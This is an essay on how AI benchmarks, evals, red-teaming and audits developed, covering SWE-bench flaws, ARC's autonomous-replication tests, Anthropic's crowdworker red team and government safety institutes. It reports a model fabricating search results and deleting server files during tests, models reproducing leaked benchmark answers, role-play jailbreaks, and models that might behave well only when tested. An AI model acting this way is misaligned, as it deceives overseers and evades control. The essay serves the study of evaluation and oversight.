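The same score can also be used both to promote a model and to warn about its risks. Developers report results on coding benchmarks when they launch models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track one of those benchmarks on its dashboard to monitor capabilities and inform discussions of safety. OpenAI also tracks progress in coding under its Preparedness Framework, its version of a frontier safety framework.

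Other benchmarks test whether a model behaves safely, so a high score is again good news. In April 2024 the industry consortium MLCommons, known for benchmarks of computing speed, published a preliminary safety benchmark for chatbots, using software it had developed with the HELM team. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes 43,090 test prompts covering seven categories of hazard. The paper says that nobody should use this version to assess a system's safety, and it withholds the names of the models tested. The benchmark was built mainly for companies that make or use models and for people who set standards. The paper mentions auditors among the other audiences that might benefit and whose needs should be considered in later versions.

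### Do benchmarks measure what their names promise?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people claim it measures. A benchmark can give the same result every time and still lack it. Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that the best-known benchmarks lacked construct validity because researchers treated them as tests of general abilities such as "visual understanding" or "language understanding". Raji had also co-written the follow-up to Gender Shades and the proposal for internal audits, so this critique of evaluation came partly from someone who did audits.

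ImageNet's creators said the benchmark offered the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world, but they took its categories from WordNet, an English dictionary database made for another purpose. Of the images in the 2011 version that researchers could trace to a country, 45% came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. For the language benchmark GLUE, the creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing or awkward formats. The eight or nine remaining tasks were all in English and did not follow any theory of what understanding a language involves.

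Raji and colleagues thought that researchers had come to use the common task method contrary to its original purpose. Jelinek and Wayne had wanted narrow, practical tasks such as transcribing speech, where researchers could check whether the test resembled the real job. Vague tasks such as "understanding" made the work glamorous again and also gave it a score. Companies could then use the score in marketing, and the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to make its products look better.

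One reply is that a test across several tasks measures a real kind of generality. A person who knows English can use it to answer a question, spot a paraphrase or follow an argument, and GLUE tested whether a system could carry what it had learned from one task to another. Raji and colleagues accepted that this could, in principle, be a well-defined thing to test. Another reply is that benchmarks have worked. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, puts them at the centre of recent progress in deep learning, and researchers first demonstrated the success of the language model BERT by testing it on GLUE.

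These are good reasons to use a benchmark to choose between methods, and Raji and colleagues never denied that benchmarks were useful. But the best available method on GLUE may not understand language in the way Microsoft's announcement implied. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly describes how scientists later came to rely on benchmarks for claims that the benchmarks were not designed to support. A researcher who picks the wrong method from a leaderboard loses some time. Misreading a benchmark is more serious in safety work, because an official who takes a low score on a biology quiz as proof that a model can't help make a weapon may let a dangerous model through.

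For broader questions, Raji and colleagues recommended other ways of evaluating models, including adversarial testing, error analysis and audits. They gave Gender Shades as an example of an audit.

### Contamination

A test also loses its value if the model has seen the answers. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which can include published benchmarks and discussions of them. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares training on test items to seeing the exam paper before the exam. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that GPT-4 had seen a minority of its exam problems during training, though it believed the results were still representative.

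Vidgen and colleagues considered hiding part of their benchmark or delaying its publication, and cited the UK safety institute, which kept details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Either step would restore the held-back data of the common task method. But outsiders can't check the quality of hidden questions, so they have to trust whoever wrote them.

### The faults in SWE-bench

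In 2026 OpenAI found both kinds of problem, invalid tests and leaked answers, in a benchmark that the whole industry had been using. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests software engineering with real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and must write a fix. Automatic tests, which the model doesn't see, then check whether the fix works and whether it breaks anything else.

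Some of those tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers adopted it as a standard measure, and the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI then had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs, and the tests checked all three although the description covered only one.

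That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that had never seen the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%, however good it was at programming.

Models had seen some of the answers, though. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only that problem's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a detail that the tests required but the problem description left out. That detail appeared in the project's later release notes.

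Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but the two errors don't simply cancel out. A model that has memorized the official fix can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail. The ranking may then partly reflect which model had more of the answers in its training data, making the benchmark unreliable even for comparing models.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated review, in which a researcher made the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, as before, and others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

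Frontier models' scores on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. The score doesn't show how many of those passes came from good programming. The Decoder reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

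OpenAI reported these findings, and the benchmarks rank its own models, so it could have an interest in discrediting a test on which rivals do well. But it published examples that anyone can check, and some count against its own models. It also warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments developers make that a model is safe enough to release.

OpenAI called both reviews audits and changed its recommendations because of them, but no rule required it or anyone else to carry them out. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable after an independent check of the whole benchmark. The benchmark's maintainers did not reply when told of the problem.

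## How did "evals" and "red-teaming" become the words of frontier developers?

In 2022 a small team in Berkeley began testing whether language models could escape their developers' control, which the standard benchmarks didn't measure. The team called this work evaluation, or "evals" for short, as machine-learning researchers did. "Red-teaming" reached AI companies from the military and computer security at about the same time. Several people who popularized these terms also asked for audits or called the assessor an auditor.

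### The Alignment Research Center's project

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. The project, which later became METR, was meant to give AI companies measurements they could base promises on. For example, a company might promise that once a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would not train a larger one until the existing model met a set standard of alignment, meaning that it reliably did what people intended.

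In *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (2022), a call for contractors that does not mention audits, Barnes offered $50 an hour for work she compared to a text-based game. The model would try to gain money and make copies of itself, while the contractors simulated the world around it and judged its choices. She described part of the job as a "red-team/blue-team type thing". Contractors would look for a step that seemed essential to seizing power and too hard for current models, then try to argue that a model could avoid the step or manage it with better prompting or training.

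In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes (2023) explained the plan to a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She wanted it to be "someone's job to look at models and decide if they're going to kill us". She thought a company might build a catastrophic system because it wrongly believed the system was safe, or because it expected a competitor to do something dangerous anyway. A good test would correct the mistaken belief, and could also ease the competitive pressure if companies agreed in advance what they would all do when a model reached a given threshold.

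Her team imagined the most plausible ways the next generation of models could cause a disaster, listed the abilities a model would need, and designed tasks to test for them. Their main threshold was autonomous replication, a model's ability to acquire money and computing power, start new copies of itself and avoid shutdown. They chose it because many other paths to disaster seemed to require the same skills.

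The team gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 the means to run commands on a server, reason in writing and hand subtasks to new copies of itself. In one task, the model had to modify the program it was running in so that the program would show how much room was left for text. One copy searched the program's code for the relevant lines and got a blank result. It saved the blank result to a file, opened the file, treated it as if it contained matches and summarized them. In other attempts, the model deleted all the files on the server. Barnes still thought it had grasped the basic idea of splitting a task into steps.

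These tests depended heavily on human judgement. Researchers played the victims of a scam because they couldn't let a model commit real crimes. They corrected some of its mistakes to see how much further it would get, and sometimes had to decide whether it had succeeded. Barnes considered this reliance on judgement a serious problem if the tests were to support safety standards, and when she discussed it she began to speak of "the auditor". She didn't want the outcome to depend on whether the auditor liked the company, so she proposed detailed written procedures that would leave little discretion.

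Barnes's slides listed "trusting auditors" as the difficulty in getting companies to accept safety standards. She suggested that a company spending over $100 million on a training run should spend more than 1% of that on evals, or at least $1 million. She hoped that a few friendly companies would adopt standards voluntarily and that governments would later make them mandatory. So in this talk, an evaluation was the test, and an auditor was the person who would apply it when a company's plans depended on the result. Brundage and colleagues drew a similar distinction three years later.

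The team, which called itself ARC Evals in 2023, had reasons to avoid the word "audit", which would have implied more assurance than the team could yet provide. It described itself as a partner of Anthropic and OpenAI in evaluating their systems, and thought it might one day certify companies. But it hadn't yet completed an evaluation that it considered authoritative, and it wrote that its methods had a long way to go before they could provide acceptable assurance.

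ARC Evals had ambitions closer to an auditor's. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview about her team's test of that model, Barnes said she wanted someone to check whether potentially dangerous systems were safe before companies built them. ARC Evals also believed that if an AI posed a significant risk of global catastrophe, its developer should not be the only one to decide whether to build or release it.

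Barnes doesn't seem to have been attached to the term "eval". In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a later podcast interview, Filan asked her what made something an evaluation rather than a benchmark. She began by saying "the word itself isn't that important". She cared about starting from a specific threat and designing a measurement that gave as much information about it as possible. She said a benchmark is usually just a set of data, whereas her team wanted a whole protocol, in which testers might first run a model on practice tasks, remove any failures unrelated to its ability, and only then run the real test. Filan hadn't asked her about audits, so her answer is only weak evidence about why she didn't use that word.

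### Model evaluation for extreme risks

In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) set out how such tests could fit into AI governance. Its 21 authors included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Paul Christiano of ARC and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

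Researchers already tested models for bias, truthfulness and offensive language. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to add dangerous capability evaluations and alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities for harm. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, help with weapons and the ability to spread copies of itself. Their rule of thumb was that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming the worst about how it would be used or what it would try to do. Bad results could lead a developer to delay or pause training, restrict release or guard the model more closely. Shevlane and colleagues also thought developers should consider reporting results to outsiders.

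This approach suited a different subject from the one fairness auditors had studied. An auditor of hiring software starts with a product and a known use. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to examine a general-purpose model before anyone knew all its uses, because they thought a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even in a seemingly low-risk setting. They excluded the risks of a model performing an important task incompetently, which they thought existing evaluations could handle better. A face classifier that misclassifies darker-skinned women is incompetent in this sense, so the paper's scope left out much of what the earlier audits had found.

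Shevlane and colleagues also gave audits a role. They expected evaluations to come from the developer's own staff, outside researchers given access by the developer, and external auditors. They defined an external model audit as a model evaluation by an independent auditor that provides, or contributes to, a judgement about whether it is safe to release a model or train a new one. They asked policymakers to make external audits mandatory for highly capable models and for developers' risk assessments. They thought that in a mature system, a developer might need approval from an auditor or a regulator before starting a risky training run.

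They also anticipated some ways audits could fail. A developer might train a model to pass an external audit without making it safer, much as Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests, so they suggested that auditors keep some tests private. A model that understood its situation might also behave well only during tests. They warned against putting too much faith in the results.

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues described the system of outside evaluators and auditors as "under-developed". A developer could test its own models right away and invite a few researchers to help, but mandatory audits needed auditors and a law. Companies could therefore immediately adopt only the parts of their proposal that didn't use the word "audit".

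### Red teams before language models

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a critical review of the practice, traces the ideas behind red-teaming back hundreds of years in war and religion. By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for a team that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and "blue team" for one that represented the United States. In computer security, a red team works out how an adversary would see a system and where it is vulnerable, while penetration testers try to break in.

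Writers on security had already distinguished red-teaming from auditing. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan, who insisted that red-teaming "is not an audit" and warned that treating it as one could lead people to share less information about vulnerabilities. Engineers have good reason to reveal weak points when they expect help with them, but may keep quiet if they expect a verdict.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red-teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet. But the leading developers had started earlier. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended red-teaming in 2020, and OpenAI had domain experts red-team its image generator DALL·E 2 before ChatGPT existed.

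### Anthropic's red team of crowdworkers

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is one of the most detailed early accounts of red-teaming. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and told them to "make the AI behave badly". At every turn of a conversation, the model gave two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

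The choices also helped make the models safer. Anthropic used them to train a second model that scored replies for harmlessness, and used the scores to build safeguards. One safeguard, rejection sampling, generated 16 replies and kept the two least harmful. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trained the model to give replies that would score well. The red team therefore took part in development, which an independent auditor would have to avoid.

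Ganguli and colleagues compared models of three sizes, with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models trained with RLHF were harder to attack, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. Rejection sampling gave the strongest protection, though often by making the model evasive. Prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made it no harder to attack than a plain one. The same prompting had looked effective in the team's earlier tests, which suggests that live attackers could find failures that a fixed set of questions had missed.

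Ganguli and colleagues deliberately didn't define "harmful" and let the crowdworkers decide what counted as a failure, whereas an auditor would have needed a definition before starting. When four people rated the same attacks, their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it only to 0.49.

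But a definition could also have narrowed the search. When reviewers sorted a sample of the attacks into 20 categories of harm, they often had to use "Other", even though Ganguli and colleagues had based the categories partly on existing lists. The search still had gaps. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template to earn money faster. Nobody asked the models for malicious code, although the training data included Python programs. Anthropic's staff also found that they could attack a model by asking it to play a malevolent character, a method missing from the data.

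Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues noted that most organisations have strong incentives not to share such findings, which can be offensive or embarrassing. They had consulted outside experts and representatives of three other companies, but felt they had made the decision to release the attacks "in a vacuum" and would have liked a neutral forum to discuss it in.

### The company invites the attack

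In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, voluntarily promised the White House that they would conduct internal and external red-teaming of major new models. This would cover risks such as biological and cyber misuse and a model's ability to copy itself. In a job advert, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, ARC Evals claimed that its work had led people to take testing for autonomous replication for granted, and mentioned that companies had pledged to do it. ARC Evals was praising its own work to recruits, so this is limited evidence of its influence.

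President Biden's executive order on AI that October mentioned red-teaming eight times, by Feffer and colleagues' count. It defined red-teaming as an organised search for an AI system's weaknesses, often under controlled conditions and "in collaboration with developers of AI". It also told federal agencies to write guidance enabling developers to run these tests.

The definition assumes that the company and the red team cooperate. The company decides to have its system attacked, chooses or approves the attackers, gives them access and receives their report. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, OpenAI asks members of its Red Teaming Network to look for novel risks or stress-test its systems, and their findings can lead to new evaluations. OpenAI treats assessments by specialist third parties, such as government safety institutes,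 as a separate activity.

This arrangement suits an organisation that wants to fix its weaknesses before an enemy finds them. The attackers need to be frank, and publishing all their findings could help real attackers. But the arrangement gives the public no assurance unless the company chooses to share the results. By contrast, the researchers who sent matched résumés to employers gave no warning and published their findings.

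### Is the term too broad?

Feffer and colleagues looked at six red-teaming exercises, on models including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and found little agreement on what the activity involved. The exercises used three main kinds of red team:

| Red team | Time and access | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts | Few limits on time (six or seven months in two cases), and sometimes a version of the model without safeguards | Risks that don't interest the people chosen |
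| Crowdworkers or visitors to an event | About 30 to 50 minutes per task, through the ordinary interface for programmers | Risks that take longer to explore |
| Other language models | Limited mainly by computing power, and usually in need of full access to the model's parameters | Kinds of offensive reply missing from the data used to detect them |

Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The public saw specific examples in only half of the cases. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems, because companies didn't have to report their fixes. Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers and found methods that ranged from typing questions by hand to tampering with a model's training data. About two-thirds of the papers dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such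 as hate speech, rather than harms nearly everyone condemns, such as leaking private information.

A promise to red-team a model could mean half a year of work by weapons specialists or an afternoon with volunteers. "Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" concluded that offering such a vague practice as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people without protecting them.

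The finding about releases needs some caution because it rests on only six cases, all taken from public reports. A company that abandoned a model after red-teaming might never have published a report, and in other cases fixing the model may have been enough. But the explanation Feffer and colleagues give doesn't depend on the number of cases. An internal team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release, while an external team may recommend it but usually can't enforce it. In a survey they cite, 98% of respondents agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models, which would bring in outsiders but still leave the company to commission the work.

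Defenders of red-teaming can reply that an open-ended search finds failures that aren't on anyone's checklist. The evidence from Feffer and colleagues supports them, since in all six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a report on Microsoft's experience, acknowledges the scepticism about red-teaming but argues that it goes beyond safety benchmarks because it imitates real attacks on a whole product instead of testing only the model inside. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes the opposite criticism to Feffer and colleagues, arguing that current practice is too narrow because it concentrates on technical vulnerabilities in models.

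Both sides can be right, because a search and a standard serve different purposes. Red-teamers who find a dangerous failure have proved that it exists. If they find nothing, a reader needs to know how long they looked, what access they had and what they ignored. Feffer and colleagues propose questions whose answers would supply this information. Before starting, the team would have to state which risk it was investigating, how much of that risk was acceptable and how it would measure success. Afterwards, it would have to report who was responsible for repairs and how to check whether they worked. A red team that answered all of these questions would be doing much of what an auditor does.

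### Others chose the word "audit"

Frontier AI could have ended up with different terms. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended third-party auditing in 2020. In 2023, Jakob Mökander and colleagues proposed auditing large language models at three levels: the company that develops a model, the model itself, and the applications people build with it. Shevlane and colleagues cited this proposal when defining an external model audit.

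Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for much the same dangers as METR, also described its work as auditing. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* states its mission as auditing advanced systems for misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Its initial focus was on models that might pretend to share their developers' aims. It divides audits into five categories:

- AI system evaluations test what a model can do and is inclined to do, and may also examine how it works inside.
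- Training design audits examine the training data, the amount of computing power and the plans for a training run.
- Deployment audits assess the risk of giving particular people access to a system, or giving the system tools such as a connection to the internet.
- Security audits check whether anyone could steal or misuse a system, and whether the system itself could get out.
- Governance audits examine the institutions that develop, regulate and audit AI.

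An evaluation is therefore one kind of audit in this scheme, and the other four cover what a test of the finished model could easily miss. Suppose a model fails every hacking task in a test. Deployment auditors might still object to giving it new tools that would make it more capable, and security auditors might find that outsiders could copy the model and train it further.

Apollo Research, which called itself an auditor, expected external auditors to have better incentives than a developer's own staff, who might go easy on colleagues. But it wrote that auditors' recommendations needed a regulator's backing, and that audits could give false confidence or help a company look safer than it was. No regulator backed Apollo's model evaluations at the time, so they lacked the consequences of an audit in the strong sense. Apollo Research and ARC Evals thus used different names for similar tests.

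### Two research communities

One explanation for the vocabulary is that the people who tested frontier models belonged to a separate research community from those who audited algorithms for discrimination. The early testers' careers give this some support. Barnes had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. According to *Engineering Lead*, an early METR job advert, the team's research lead, Daniel Ziegler, had also come from OpenAI, where he worked on RLHF and the infrastructure for GPT-3. The team rented space in an office that effective altruists shared. In her slides, Barnes described effective altruism as a source of "smart undergrads excited to help with AI safety", and compared her team's work with benchmarks such as BIG-bench. People with this background would naturally call a test an evaluation.

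Developers' employees also helped bring the field together. Jade Leung of OpenAI, one of Shevlane's co-authors, co-organised a workshop on "dangerous capabilities evaluations" in February 2023. Attendees who might otherwise have used different terms could have picked up "evaluations" there.

There is less evidence that funders influenced the choice of words. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, advised ARC Evals. But this doesn't show that any funder cared whether the team called its work evaluation or auditing.

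The citations suggest that work on evaluations and work on audits were not strictly separate. Shevlane and colleagues cited three papers by Deborah Raji and her co-authors. They cited the one proposing internal audits when they suggested that developers set up a safety team independent of the people building the models. They also held up fairness research as an example to follow, because its early findings of gender and racial bias had stimulated new areas of research. Some people had signed both kinds of proposal. Barnes, Bengio, Leung and Anthropic's Jack Clark had all co-written *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* with many others.

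So at least some of the people who popularised "evaluation" knew about audits and supported them, though separate training could still have influenced their everyday choice of word. A few careers and one reference list are too little evidence to judge how far apart the two communities were as a whole. Counting citations across many papers would measure that distance better, but it wouldn't explain why people chose a word, because a researcher can cite an audit and still call her own test an eval, as Shevlane and colleagues more or less did.

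## Why were government safety institutes set up to evaluate rather than to audit?

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind, to evaluate AI systems rather than audit them, although the problem it described seemed to call for auditors. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said that most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that no outsider could verify the results. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the same year that AI companies could not mark their own homework.

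The institute would run evaluations, do research on AI safety and help others share information. The government defined evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties. It said they were not a pass/fail test and set no conditions for release. The institute was "not a regulator", and it would not designate any system "safe" or take responsibility for anyone's decision to release one.

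The paper mentions auditing only in passing, as a field whose best practices might help with testing safeguards. The government didn't explain why it preferred "evaluation" to "audit", and may never have compared the two words. It explained only why the institute would not certify models or regulate companies.

The word "evaluation" may have come from the staff. Jade Leung, who had helped organise the 2023 workshop on dangerous capability evaluations while at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, is head of AI safety at its American counterpart, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Both had co-written "Model evaluation for extreme risks", and a government that hired people like them could start evaluating at once.

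### A test that could have been an audit

Some of the institute's early work resembled that of fairness auditors. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers, varying the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, and asked a language model to recommend careers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

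This is a correspondence test much like the one with Emily and Lakisha. But the institute didn't name the model or compare the result with any rule the model's developer was supposed to follow, so nobody was accountable for the 80-point gap.

The institute later moved away from such questions. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Auditors of hiring software could borrow a standard from discrimination law, but there was no comparable standard for judging when a model gave too much help to someone building a weapon.

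### The argument from immature science

In its paper on methods, the institute called the testing of advanced AI "a nascent science, with virtually no established standards of best practice". Later in 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* judged the science too young for certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

Certifying a model as safe more or less means claiming that nobody will get it to do serious harm. To support that claim, testers would have to find the most that a capable and determined user could get the model to do. But users think of new prompts, connect models to new tools or train them further, and the institute admitted that it was far from finding that maximum. Testers also can't ask a novice to make a nerve agent, so they use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and then have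 to show that the resemblance is close enough for the results to apply. A certificate based on such tests would lead people to rely on a level of safety that the tests had not shown.

A little arithmetic shows how hard it is to prove that something won't happen. Suppose testers try 300 times to get a model's help with a weapon and fail every time:

- Successes in 300 attempts: 0
- Highest success rate compatible with this, at 95% confidence: 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%
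- Successes to expect at that rate in 10,000 attempts: about 100

The calculation also assumes that later attackers will be no cleverer than the testers.

The institute described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they suggest a worrying jump in capability, staff spend another week or two on manual work, such as designing new attacks. They move on to several weeks of full expert red-teaming only if that also raises concerns. This stage may include human uplift studies, which compare how people perform using the AI with how they perform using existing tools such as internet search. The institute conceded that the automated tests were not very accurate, and that it didn't know how far they could replace the slower ones. If the automated tests missed a worrying jump, testing could therefore stop before the slower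 methods were used.

All this is a good reason not to pass a model, but a much weaker reason not to fail one. Testers need only one successful attack to disprove a claim that a model's safeguards can't be broken. When the institute worked with the company Faculty AI in 2023, users broke a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts. Safeguards have since improved. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. But they could still find some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. An examiner with that evidence could reject a developer's claim, even if no amount of testing would have justified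 accepting it.

Someone would still have to decide how long safeguards should hold out. Safeguards that last several hours might stop a bored teenager but not a hostile state. Better testing can't settle this, because it depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* recounts that, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier models should not have some capabilities without appropriate mitigations. These capabilities included helping with chemical and biological weapons and evading human oversight. Sixteen companies also committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. But that November, Ilott, then the institute's director, and Leung wrote that they were still working out specific thresholds with industry, academics and other governments.

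So part of what the institute called immature science was really a set of political decisions that had not yet been made. A House of Commons committee took a similar view in November 2026. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wanted ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, and the institute to supply the technical evidence.

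### Checking a narrower claim

An auditor doesn't have to certify that a model is safe, any more than a financial auditor has to certify that a company is a good investment. The claims a developer makes about a model vary a great deal in how much science it takes to check them:

| Developer's claim | What an assessor needs | Could an assessor have checked it in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| We released the same version that we tested | Company records and a way to compare versions | Yes, with access |
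| The model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks under the conditions we describe | The tasks, the model and the developer's set-up | Yes, within the limits of chance |
| The model is below the threshold in our own safety policy | A precise threshold and a serious attempt at elicitation | Partly |
| The model is safe | An agreed meaning of "safe" and knowledge of everything users might get the model to do | No |

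The AI Security Institute ruled out certification, but in the same post it listed independent verification of companies' claims about capabilities and safety as a benefit of outside evaluation. It thought that evaluators with no conflict of interest could test such claims and give the public more confidence in them.

The institute's procedures were also closer to an audit than its disclaimers suggested. Before getting access to a model, staff wrote down their methods, their scoring rules, the comparisons they would make and the kinds of headline claims they expected to report. They then reviewed and approved the plans and draft reports. The institute compared this to preregistration, the practice of publishing a study's design before collecting the data. It also hoped eventually to define in advance which results would put a model above a threshold, just as an auditor has to set the standard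 before seeing the results.

But the AI Safety Institute did not give a conclusion that outsiders could rely on. It gave developers feedback without any warranty that the feedback was accurate, kept the details of its methods confidential and planned to publish only some of its results. It described itself as "a secondary check" and "a supplementary layer of oversight", but it's hard to see how the public could put much weight on a check done on these terms.

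Secrecy does make cheating harder, and publishing some results would help attackers. Caution about narrow verdicts is also reasonable, because a company could collect government confirmation of a dozen small claims and advertise them together as proof of safety. Ilott and Leung seem to have had a similar concern when they insisted that the tests were not "government safety certificates". But accountants face the same problem, known as the expectations gap, and they respond by stating what they checked and how confident they are. Because the science is immature, the institutes have reason to do the same rather than give no verdict at all.

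### Testing by invitation

The institute couldn't make anyone submit to an audit, which was a simpler reason not to call itself an auditor. Leading companies had pledged to give its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access to their systems, but in the institute's founding paper the government wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

An evaluator can get a lot from a willing company. The institute wanted a version of each model that its developer had not trained to refuse harmful requests, the means to switch off other safeguards and train the model further, the company's own test results, and regular conversations with the people who knew the model best. A hostile company could make all of this slow and difficult to get, even under a legal order, so a friendly partner may well learn more about a model than an inspector would.

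But as a partner without legal powers, the institute can't demand to see models or records that a developer would rather withhold. A joint committee of MPs and peers complained in September 2026 that developers still engaged with the institute voluntarily. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee also found that British regulators had no power to test AI systems before release or to stop the release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.

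That autumn, Britain also learned how much its access to new models depended on the US government. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The institute confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, though ministers never confirmed any wider loss. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he cautioned that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

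An Act of Parliament would only partly solve this. It could make an examination a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American company could avoid the examination by not selling its newest model there.

### An institute inside a measurement agency

The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden's executive order on AI. It placed the institute in NIST, which publishes measurement methods and technical standards but doesn't regulate companies. NIST had helped define how researchers score speech recognition, so evaluation was already part of its work.

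The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) points out in a comparison with AI. NIST can also measure and publish, but the AI standards it helps to develop are voluntary.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had for too long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In the same statement he promised that the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. Its focus areas in March 2026 included the adoption of American AI and competition with China, according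 to slides from NIST (2026).

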